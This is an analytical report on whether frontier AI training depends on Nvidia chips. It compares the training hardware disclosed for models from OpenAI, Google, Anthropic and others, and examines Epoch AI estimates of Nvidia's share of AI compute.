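# How far frontier AI training depends on Nvidia GPUs

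## Training chips and what makes a supplier a chokepoint

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which it first sold for drawing images in video games. Around 2012 researchers found that the same chips were good at training artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier training run, which trains a model at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time, now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People who write about AI often treat all such training as dependent on Nvidia, and much of the case for American limits on chip exports to China assumes that this is at least roughly true. Evaluating that assumption requires some knowledge of how a training run uses its chips, and a stricter definition of dependence than a large market share.

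### How a training run uses hardware

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training a computer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how badly the network predicted each next token, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and for a language model they estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

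total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen on the way forward through the network, and about four happen on the way back, when the software works out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. APNIC's *GPU fabrics for GenAI workloads* (2023), a technical article from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, gives a range of 6 to 8; the higher value fits runs that recompute intermediate results to save memory.

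Meta's LLaMA 2, released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The number of chips needed is that total divided by what one chip does in the time available, which is its peak speed times its utilisation (the share of peak that a real run achieves) times the number of seconds. APNIC rounds the total to 8 × 10²³, assumes Nvidia's A100 chip runs at 624 trillion FLOP per second with 30% utilisation, and gets 7,066 chips for a one-week run. For GPT-4, whose size OpenAI never published, APNIC estimates 275,574 chips for one week, or about 23,000 for twelve weeks. Both estimates are probably too low, because 624 trillion is double the A100's ordinary peak in 16-bit arithmetic.

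GPUs are one kind of AI accelerator, a chip built to do this matrix arithmetic. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, accelerators that one large buyer designs or commissions for itself. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), which summarizes a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, describes a modern GPU as a collection of matrix-multiplication cores attached to fast memory and finds that GPUs have come to look much like TPUs.

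That fast memory matters as much as the cores. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked in layers right beside the processor, because cores sit idle while they wait for data. Each chip has a limited amount of it. Nvidia's H100, the A100's successor, carries 80 gigabytes, while the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, before any of the working data that training adds. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a guide for the AI Now Institute, reports that memory bandwidth has also lagged, growing by only 1.65 times from the A100 to the H100 while arithmetic speed grew more than sixfold.

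Developers split a model over many chips, which must then exchange data constantly over two networks. The faster network connects a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, through links so fast that software can treat them almost as one chip. The wider network between servers and racks reaches more machines but offers much less bandwidth per accelerator, as SemiAnalysis' *Scale-up vs. scale-out networking* explains. The hardware appendix of *Breaking Routing And Inter-device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives figures for one cluster of H100s in groups of four. Each chip can send 450 gigabytes per second to its neighbours in the group, while its adapter to the outside network carries 50 gigabytes per second. Nvidia uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, as an example of why this difference matters. The chips holding those sub-networks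 must all exchange data with one another at once, and the exchange slows down badly if some of them can be reached only over the slower network.

A lab that buys compute for frontier training is therefore buying a whole system. A rival chip can match the rated arithmetic speed of Nvidia's and still fall short because of its memory, its links to other chips or its software.

The work also comes in several kinds. Pretraining is the long pass over text that the rule of thumb describes, and it ties thousands of chips into one closely coordinated job. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers, which can be done on separate, more loosely connected chips. Inference means running the finished model for users, in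 many copies that each need comparatively few chips. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. A year earlier, most of its research and training compute had gone into experiments rather than final training runs. A company could thus serve its users on one supplier's chips and pretrain on another's, and its total stock of hardware would not show which chips it used for the frontier run.

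### Who designs, makes, owns and rents the chips

Nvidia designs the processor and the system around it but owns no chip factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the silicon, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply most of the memory. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a paper for competition authorities, describes this division of labour and adds the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Another manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one module. AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in GPUs, works the same way, as do Google and Amazon with their custom chips.

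Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting every chip into a number of H100s by its peak 8-bit speed, and warns that this only roughly tracks real performance. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google is unusual because it designs TPUs, owns data centres, trains its own models and rents capacity to competitors. It also rents capacity from SpaceX, which now leases out part of its own.

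Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. For OpenAI, this means a cloud company controls access to the chips already running, while Nvidia controls the supply of new ones.

### What counts as a chokepoint

A supplier is a chokepoint for frontier training when four conditions all hold. First, supply is concentrated, so that one firm or a very few provide nearly everything a buyer could use. Second, the product is necessary, meaning that without it a developer cannot train at frontier scale, or can do so only at ruinous cost. Third, switching time, the time a developer needs to move frontier training to another supplier at the same scale, is long. Fourth, someone can withhold supply, whether the seller or another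 party such as a government. By September 2023, as Vipra and Myers West record, American rules barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 in China, even though it had strong commercial reasons to sell there.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) looks for places where a small number of actors control the flow of assets. This covers concentration and control but not how quickly a customer could find an alternative. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Piyush Akimitsu emphasizes substitution, arguing that a concentration figure is informative only if buyers would find it hard to switch to products outside the market being measured. If that market is defined too broadly, the figure is misleading.

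A high market share, in other words, meets the first condition and may meet no other.

Shortages are harder to distinguish from chokepoints because buyers experience both the same way. In 2023 buyers faced a long waiting list for H100s, and Microsoft named the availability of GPUs as a business risk in its annual report and was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware. Unlike a shortage, which ends when production catches up with demand, a cut-off lasts until whoever ordered it lifts it. The two can overlap. Vipra and Myers West cite observers who noticed Nvidia making its largest allocations to small cloud firms and holding back on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which were developing their own chips. If the observers were right, Nvidia was withholding supply, but its power to do so would last about as long as the shortage.

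Monopoly pricing is a different problem from a supply cutoff, because a laboratory that overpays can still train its model. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ%. For gallium, a metal that chips contain in tiny amounts, θ is close to zero, so even a huge price rise hardly matters, and the only real danger is not getting any. Accelerators are a large part of the cost of a training run. If they made up half of it, a 20% price rise would add 10% to the bill. Nvidia's gross margin, which the OECD puts above 70%, is therefore a real burden on its customers, and the larger it is, the more reason they have to help a competitor enter the market.

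A laboratory that loses its chip supplier can keep running the chips it already has, but its computing capacity stops growing. How much that matters depends on how fast its competitors are growing, which at present is very fast. Epoch estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later, so it had held more than three quarters of its capacity for less than a year. If competitors' compute multiplies by a factor *g* each year and switching suppliers takes *T* years, a laboratory that adds no compute in the meantime ends up behind by a factor of *gᵀ*.

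A supplier with a small market share can be harder to replace than one with a large share. Suppose one supplier, Alder, sells 95% of the world's accelerators, but its customers' software runs just as well on other chips, its rivals have idle factories, and any customer could leave within a month. Suppose another, Birch, sells 20%, but its customers have built their software and data centres around its chips, their engineers are used to working with them, and leaving would take five years.

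Birch is a chokepoint for its customers and Alder is not one for anybody, even though Alder's market is more concentrated by the usual measure. That measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, adds up the squares of all market shares in per cent. Alder's market scores at least 9,025. Birch's scores 2,000 if five equal firms share it, not far above the 1,800 at which American agencies begin to call a market highly concentrated. But if each supplier stopped deliveries, Alder's customers would be set back a month and Birch's five years. If compute grows fourfold a year, that delay would leave Alder's former customers about 11% below where they would have been, and Birch's behind by a factor of 1,024. Nobody should expect compute to quadruple every year for five more years, but even if it only doubled each year, Birch's former customers would be behind by a factor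 of 32.

The conclusion about Alder, however, depends on those idle factories. If its rivals made 5% of the world's accelerators and were already at full capacity, they would have to raise output twentyfold to replace it. One customer could switch in a month, but all of them together could not, so switching time has to include the time needed to reach the same scale. The conclusion about Birch is also limited, because a firm that buys nothing from Birch loses nothing if Birch stops supplying. Birch matters to frontier AI only if frontier laboratories are among its customers. For those customers, the relevant figure is Birch's share among the suppliers they could actually use, which is 100%.

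### Where the claim about Nvidia comes from

An early study of chip chokepoints, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), placed them mostly among the suppliers that chip designers such as Nvidia depend on. Khan, Mann and Peterson wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, to identify where China was weak. They used "chokepoints" for items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies make. They listed China's greatest weaknesses as design software, licensed circuit designs, certain materials, advanced factories and manufacturing equipment, with equipment the most severe. GPUs were not on that list, although the study described them as the most used chip for training AI, in a market that Nvidia and AMD dominated. The researchers even judged one Chinese training chip, Huawei's Ascend 910, competitive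 with the leading firms' products, though TSMC manufactured it.

In a September 2023 guide, Vipra and Myers West shifted the argument from countries to companies. They wrote that compute was "profoundly monopolized" at certain steps of its supply, each controlled by one company or a few. They thought Nvidia's nearest competitors were at least a year behind, and they considered CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, equally important because developers had built a large stock of software around it. Their concern was market power, but they also noted exceptions that later accounts tend to omit. Google had trained its PaLM models on TPUs, used them for Gemini as well, and had Anthropic as a TPU customer.

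Unlike Vipra and Myers West, who saw a problem, Sastry and colleagues saw an opportunity in the extremely concentrated supply chain for chips. They argued that governments could oversee AI through hardware because of this concentration and because chips are easy to detect, count and deny to people. They also cautioned that the structure of the supply chain could change. Their widely cited figure for Nvidia, over 90%, is its share of data-centre GPU design. It excludes TPUs and Trainium, which are not GPUs, so a company could train all its models on them without changing the figure.

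### Three premises

As it circulates today, the claim that frontier training depends on Nvidia joins three premises, each of which could fail while the others stood.

The factual basis of the chokepoint claim is that frontier models are trained on Nvidia chips. If this means every frontier model, a single one trained on other hardware refutes it, and Google's PaLM was arguably such a model before anyone had made the claim in its current form. A weaker version, that *most* frontier developers train on Nvidia chips and could not do without them, is consistent with PaLM and is the version worth debating.

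Another premise is that the dependence is acute because chips improve so much between generations that a laboratory without Nvidia's newest falls too far behind to compete. The early literature gives two very different figures for this gap. Vipra and Myers West write that a large model built on chips from older manufacturing processes would cost at least 33 times as much. They also cite a measurement by the software company MosaicML in which the H100 trained about 2.3 times as fast as the A100. A laboratory could make up for a factor of 2.3 by buying more of the older chips and finding the electricity to run them, but a factor of 33 would leave it unable to compete. Neither figure compares Nvidia's newest chip with the newest from Google or AMD, which is the comparison a customer thinking of leaving Nvidia would make.

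The remaining premise is that the dependence will last. Vipra and Myers West expected switching costs to stay "at least moderately high" even once software as good as Nvidia's existed, because teams would still have to move their work over. But Nvidia's largest customers are investing in their own chips, and more recently AMD agreed to supply OpenAI, as the OECD mentions. How long the dependence lasts will depend on whether such alternatives can handle a full-scale frontier training run, and whether anyone can manufacture enough of them, since most rival designs must share TSMC's production lines with Nvidia's.

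## Which frontier models were trained on Nvidia chips

Read strictly, the first premise of the chokepoint claim is that developers train *all* their frontier models on Nvidia chips. Google's PaLM may be an exception, but it dates from 2022, when training runs were much smaller, so recent models are a better test.

Few developers disclose which chips they used to train a model, so the source of each claim matters. The best evidence is a technical document from the laboratory itself. The chip's seller also knows what it delivered, but it profits from the publicity. The fact that a laboratory owns a large cluster is much weaker evidence, since the laboratory may use those chips for inference.

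### OpenAI and Google

Most of the evidence about OpenAI comes from Nvidia. In *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, posted on Nvidia's blog the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Eassa wrote that OpenAI had trained and deployed the model on Nvidia infrastructure, including Hopper and GB200 NVL72 systems. Hopper is the chip generation of the H100, and the GB200 NVL72 is a rack that joins 72 GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell. The word "including" leaves open whether OpenAI also used other hardware, and Eassa does not say how the two generations divided the work. He is more definite about Gen-4.5, a video model that he says Runway developed entirely on Nvidia GPUs, from the first research to inference. The difference may only be one of wording, but Nvidia had good reason to say that all of GPT-5.2's training ran on its chips if that was true.

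The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is better because both Nvidia and OpenAI commented on the training hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the model was trained on "~100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVLink72, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Both statements appear in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Brockman confirmed the scale but did not name the manufacturer, so the evidence that the GPUs were Nvidia's comes from Huang.

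PC Gamer took Huang's figure of 100,000 to mean server racks, which cannot be right. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be 7.2 million GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's count of publicly known clusters, lists about 2.1 million Grace Blackwell GPUs: 100,128 in operation on 1 July 2026, 308,640 being installed, and 1.66 million only announced. Brockman spoke of GPUs, and 100,000 of those fill about 1,400 racks. Astra's run alone would have needed nearly all the Grace Blackwell GPUs the index lists as operating, so either many more came online during the summer or the index misses a lot of private capacity.

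Eassa, writing for Nvidia, claims only that developers trained "the majority" of today's leading large language models on Nvidia platforms. Google is the obvious exception.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model was trained on Google's TPUs, using Google's JAX and ML Pathways software. The card also states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This rules out Google having pretrained a model on Nvidia chips and only finished it on TPUs.

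Google has trained its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, since the first generation. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (Gemini Team) reports that Google used two versions of the TPU for that family and trained its largest member, Gemini Ultra, on TPUv4 chips in several data centres. The model card for *Gemini 2.5 Flash* also lists TPUs as the training hardware, as does the card that Google DeepMind (2026) published in July for a robotics model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

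The most important case is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The newsletter writer thezvi went through its model card and reports that Google trained it on TPUs, again with JAX and ML Pathways (thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The account is second-hand, but the statement is hard to misread and agrees with the earlier model cards.

Google's models count against the claim that all frontier models were trained on Nvidia chips only if they are frontier models themselves. In the summer of 2026 there was some reason to doubt that they were. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged that Google needed a more capable base model to catch up with the leaders, and said it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building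 much larger* (2026). Two months later, the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. However, thezvi would still rather use the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

It is harder to say how Argon's training run compares in size with Astra's. Pichai was comparing the Gemini 4 run with Google's own earlier ones, and he spoke of Gemini 4 in general, so he may not have meant the run that produced Argon. Still, Argon is a frontier model, since it ties with OpenAI's flagship on a broad index. Google also has Nvidia chips, and Eassa lists Google Cloud among the companies that rent out Blackwell. Google's researchers may well use some of them for experiments, but that would not make them necessary for training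 Gemini. The claim that all frontier training runs on Nvidia chips is false.

### Other developers

The evidence on the remaining laboratories is much thinner. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., June 2026) collects public reports on which chips each one trains on. It links both Anthropic and OpenAI to Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium over successive generations of models, but says neither company discloses which hardware trained which model, or in what proportions. The paper was published before Brockman's remark about Astra.

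Among Anthropic's data-centre deals that state their size in gigawatts of electrical power, Air Street Press counts 6 gigawatts, of which only 1 is for Nvidia systems. It considers the other 5 an underestimate, because Anthropic's agreements for TPUs and Trainium are only partly disclosed in gigawatts. The contracts cannot show which chips trained any particular Claude model, because the capacity may not exist yet and much of it may go to inference. They do make Anthropic the most likely developer, after Google, to have trained a frontier model without Nvidia chips.

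xAI, the developer of the Grok models, looks like the opposite case. Its Colossus 1 cluster has 200,000 Hopper GPUs, the largest Hopper installation that Air Street Press tracks, and in July 2026 it was installing about 110,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2. A company would hardly build clusters of that size and then train its main models on something else. But this is an inference from what xAI owns.

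Air Street Press lists 49,152 Nvidia Hopper GPUs in Meta's clusters for generative AI, whereas Ríos and colleagues describe Meta as using a combination of Google and AMD chips, without naming a model. Both could be true, since Meta has many data centres. The Hopper figure is the more concrete evidence because it is a count of specific machines, and Meta probably trained at least one important model on them.

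Eassa names the French developer Mistral among the laboratories training on Blackwell. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that Mistral uses Nvidia hardware through the cloud company CoreWeave, and Air Street Press reports that its cluster of 13,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in France recently went live. Amazon used both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia chips for its Nova Pro model, according to Epoch AI data that Ríos and colleagues cite. They also report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model only on Nvidia chips and, according to press reports, V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips.

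The table lists the evidence for which chips trained each model, and the last column rates how strong that evidence is. Where no source names a model, the row describes the developer instead.

| Model | Date | Disclosed training hardware | Who says so | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Nvidia Hopper and GB200 NVL72 | Nvidia, through Eassa | Fairly firm that Nvidia chips did the training; open on whether others took part |
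| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | More than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs | Huang and Brockman, in PC Gamer | Fairly firm; both give the scale, only Huang the make |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | TPUv4 | Gemini Team | Firm; developer's own paper |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | TPUs | Google DeepMind | Firm; developer's own model card |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September 2026 | TPUs | Google's model card, through thezvi | Fairly firm; second-hand |
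| Claude models (Anthropic) | Several generations | Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, in unknown proportions | Public reports, through Ríos and colleagues | Weak; no model named |
| Grok models (xAI) | Clusters as of July 2026 | Nvidia Hopper and Grace Blackwell | Air Street Press | Weak; inferred from clusters |
| Meta's models | Clusters as of July 2026 | Nvidia Hopper; or Google and AMD chips | Air Street Press; Ríos and colleagues | Weak; sources disagree |
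| Mistral's models | 2025–2026 | Nvidia, including Blackwell | Eassa; Ríos and colleagues; Air Street Press | Weak for any one model; fairly good for the company |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | December 2024 | Trainium and Nvidia | Epoch AI, through Ríos and colleagues | Moderate; second-hand, proportions unknown |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Nvidia only | Ríos and colleagues | Moderate; second-hand |
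| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | Nvidia and Huawei | Press reports, through Ríos and colleagues | Weak; not in DeepSeek's own documents |

### How much developers disclose

The gaps in the table are typical. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database of notable models records training hardware for only 38% of closed models, those whose parameters the developer has not released. They add that the share of closed-model developers who report their hardware directly must be even lower.

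Google is more open than its competitors about which chips it trains on, but its model cards do not always name the chip. The hardware entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) only refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model from which Google developed 3.7 Flash.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are easier to study in bulk. Ríos and colleagues conducted what they believe is the first systematic audit of the hardware used to train them. They took roughly the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, as of early May 2026. Their software collected each model's card and, where they existed, the linked research paper and code repository, then searched these for words associated with particular chips, such as "Trainium" for Amazon or "CUDA" for Nvidia. A strong signal could be enough to identify the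 hardware, while a language model made the final judgement when signals were weaker.

The software found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%) and no sign of any chip for more than 40%.

The audit found evidence of Nvidia chips for 41% of the models, but Nvidia's share of training could be higher. The audit found information about the chips used for at most 60% of the models, about 2,326, and Nvidia appeared in at least 68% of those. Nvidia's share of the whole sample would be 41% if developers trained all the remaining models on other chips, and over 80% if they trained them all on Nvidia's. The audit cannot narrow this range because developers who don't disclose their chips may differ from those who do.

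Those bounds also assume that the signals are correct, which is doubtful. Ríos and colleagues count a mention of CUDA as strong evidence, but a model card often includes a few lines of code for running the finished model, and that code may well mention CUDA if it is meant for an Nvidia GPU. Such a mention is not evidence of which chips the developer used for training. The same problem arises with other manufacturers, since the list of strong signals includes "Snapdragon", a Qualcomm chip for mobile phones that few people would use to train a model of any size. On balance, the errors probably favour Nvidia, because CUDA is so common in AI code. The software could also miss some training hardware, since it did not track Cerebras or SambaNova, two smaller chip companies whose hardware has also trained language models.

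The audit's choice of sample limits what it can show about frontier training more than its errors do. Downloads measure popularity, and most popular open-weight models are small. A model trained on eight GPUs counts as much as one that needed 20,000. The audit also excludes the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is good evidence that Nvidia is the usual choice among people who publish models, and that many of them do not report their hardware.

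Research papers have a similar bias. Air Street Press counts how often papers mention each kind of accelerator and projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, including 44,715 (about 91%) of Nvidia chips. Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in the same year that Google used them to train a model that matched GPT-6 Astra. Academics mostly use hardware they can buy or rent in small amounts, and the largest developers publish less of their best work, so a chip can be central to frontier training even if few papers mention it.

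### Models that do not fit one column

Some models, such as Amazon's Nova Pro, would be hard to classify even with full disclosure because they were trained on a mix of Nvidia and other chips, in this case Amazon's Trainium. A yes-or-no label would make Nvidia look either indispensable or irrelevant. Amazon's dependence on Nvidia is better measured by how much worse off it would have been without the Nvidia chips. If they did a fraction *s* of the work, and the other chips could have taken it over at their usual speed, the run would have taken 1/(1 − *s*) times as long. That is about 11% longer if *s* is 10%, twice as long if it is 50%, and ten times as long if it is 90%, which for a frontier model amounts to not finishing. Amazon's proportions are unknown, so Nova Pro could be anywhere on this scale.

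This problem will probably arise with more models. Air Street Press counts 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 gigawatts of other hardware in OpenAI's contracts, though it notes that most of the other hardware has not been built yet.

A developer could also pretrain a model on one company's chips and tune it on another's. The pretraining hardware is then better evidence of dependence, because a laboratory that lost its Nvidia supply could more easily move reinforcement learning to other hardware, since it doesn't need chips to be as tightly connected. But the pretraining hardware is weaker evidence of a laboratory's overall dependence when reinforcement learning uses a larger share of its compute.

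The Hugging Face audit is harder to interpret because many people publish modified versions of somebody else's model, and the documentation for a modified version may describe only the hardware used for tuning. For example, someone can use a single Nvidia GPU to tune a small model that its original developer pretrained on a thousand TPUs. A search for chip names in the tuned model's documentation would then find only the GPU.

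Moving a model between chips also changes its behaviour slightly. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters, and different chips add in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A large model does a vast number of such sums. Ríos and colleagues cite research that found differences of up to 9% in a model's accuracy, partly because of the hardware it ran on, and other work in which models did worse on a platform other than the one they were trained on. A developer can still split training between two kinds of chip, but has to keep these differences under control.

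A model can also depend on Nvidia through distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. If a laboratory uses TPUs to train a model on text generated by GPT-5.2, that model depends on Nvidia historically, because GPT-5.2 would not exist without Nvidia's chips. But the laboratory needs no Nvidia chips of its own, and it could still use the text if Nvidia stopped selling them. It does need someone else to keep training better models to imitate. If only Nvidia's customers could do that, the laboratory would still depend on Nvidia indirectly, but Google can also train such models without Nvidia's hardware.

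Gemini 3 Pro could be said to depend on Nvidia chips indirectly if it learned from the output of models trained on them. Google DeepMind lists AI-generated synthetic data among its training material and does not name the models that produced it. The most likely source is Google's own earlier models, which it trained on TPUs. Even if some of the text came from elsewhere, counting it as dependence on Nvidia would make the claim trivial, because the public web now contains a lot of text by ChatGPT and almost every new model has therefore learned something from an Nvidia-trained one. The web also contains text by Gemini, so by the same reasoning OpenAI's models would depend on TPUs.

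### What is left of the first premise

Google's models show that not all frontier training runs on Nvidia chips, so it is unsafe to assume that a government could reach every frontier developer through Nvidia alone. A claim limited to the other developers is easier to defend. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on Nvidia hardware, and GPT-6 Astra too if Huang is right about the make of chip. xAI and Mistral very probably train on Nvidia hardware, Meta probably does, and Amazon used it for part of Nova Pro's training. Anthropic has used it to an unknown extent, perhaps a small one.

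At most, this evidence shows that most frontier developers other than Google train at least partly on Nvidia chips, and that no American or European developer other than Google has publicly documented a frontier model trained without them. Ríos and colleagues found one Chinese laboratory, Zhipu, whose own documents list Huawei's chips as training hardware, so China may already have an exception. The premise would be weaker still if an Anthropic model card showed that a recent Claude was trained entirely on TPUs or Trainium.

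This version of the claim is about which chips developers use. The chokepoint claim also requires that developers could not do without Nvidia's chips, and a list of training hardware cannot establish that. OpenAI may have trained Astra on Nvidia chips because no others would have worked, or because they were the easiest to get in sufficient numbers, and the table would look the same either way.

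## How much of the world's AI compute Nvidia supplies

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute range from about 60% to over 90%, mostly because the sources count different things.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, the latest quarter cited by Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* in mid-November. Google supplied 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and Huawei 3.2%. The article also cites a New York Times estimate that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips used in big AI projects.

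Epoch's own numbers can produce nearly the whole range. For example, excluding Google's chips reduces the total from 100 to 74.6, which raises Nvidia's share from 62.5% to about 84% (62.5 ÷ 74.6).

| Chips counted, April to June 2026 | Nvidia's share of their computing power |
|---|---|
| All five designers | 62.5% |
| All except Google's | 84% |
| All except Google's and Amazon's | 89% |
| GPUs only (Nvidia and AMD) | 94% |

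The 89% is roughly Nvidia's share of the open market, meaning chips that a company can buy and install in its own building, so it suits a buyer who wants to do that. For Anthropic, which already rents both TPUs and Trainium, 62.5% is more informative. The distinction between chips that can be bought and chips that can only be rented is also becoming less clear. Google's chief financial officer, quoted by the investor Tunguz (2026), said that Google first delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, though most of the revenue will come in 2027.

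The New York Times figure probably leaves out custom chips too, because a count of all AI chips would put Nvidia far lower. Epoch AI's quarterly table gives median estimates of 1.03 million chips shipped by Nvidia and 780,000 by Google in July to September 2025. When AMD, Huawei and a corrected figure for Amazon are included in the total, Nvidia has about 42% of the units but 64% of the computing power, because its chips are more powerful. Its B300, a Blackwell model, counts as 2.5 H100s, while the TPU that Google was mainly buying at the time counts as 0.9.

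The market is highly concentrated by any measure of computing power. Even with all five designers included, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 4,600, well over twice the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Nvidia therefore comes close to meeting the first condition for a chokepoint, concentrated supply. The choice of measure matters more for the second condition, necessity, because a quarter of new compute comes from a company that trains frontier models without Nvidia chips.

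### How Epoch makes its estimates

Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. It takes Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI compute, divides it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each part by an estimated price. For July to September 2025, for instance, it estimates that Nvidia sold $23.3 billion of B300s at $43,000 each, or 541,000 chips. At 2.5 H100s per chip, that is 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

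Figures from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, provide a check on this method. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, a fairly small error for an outside estimate, but Nvidia's shipments are also easier to estimate than any other company's.

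Google's numbers need more guesswork. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, estimates how much of it comes from TPUs (about $12 billion in 2025), and divides by a price that it also has to estimate:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch considers margins of 50% and 65% both plausible for TPUs. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price.

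The remaining estimates are even less reliable. AMD reports its AI GPUs together with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to guess the split. For Huawei, it relies on outside estimates, which range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis) for 2025. In January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million, so Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

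The 62.5% figure for Nvidia's share is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly run from about two thirds of the median to one and a half times the median. If Google's true output for April to June 2026 was one and a half times the estimate, and the other estimates were right, Nvidia's share was 55%. If Google's output was two thirds of the estimate, Nvidia's share was 68%. Epoch also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, Intel's accelerators and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras, which it thinks make up less than 10% of the world's stock. If they also made up 10% of shipments, Nvidia's share would fall from 62.5% to about 56%.

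H100-equivalents also miss differences in utilisation because they count only peak speed. If Nvidia's chips ran at 40% of their peak in practice and all others ran at 30%, Nvidia's chips would do about 69% of the world's AI computing with 62.5% of the rated capacity. However, Epoch AI considers the conversion more accurate for training than for other work, since training is more often limited by arithmetic speed than by memory.

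### Share of the stock and share of new chips

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share of all AI compute sold since the start of 2022 fell from 100% in early 2022 to about 65% at the end of 2025. Much of this fall comes from gaps in the early data. Epoch has no figures for Google before late 2022 and none for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. Nvidia's share was 100% in early 2022 because the data covered no other company, although Google was already training large models on TPUs.

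Comparing only Nvidia and Google avoids most of this problem. Adding up the medians in Epoch's table gives Nvidia 87% of the two companies' combined total at the end of 2023, 83% a year later and 79% by the autumn of 2025. So Nvidia has lost share to Google, but much more slowly than in the headline figures.

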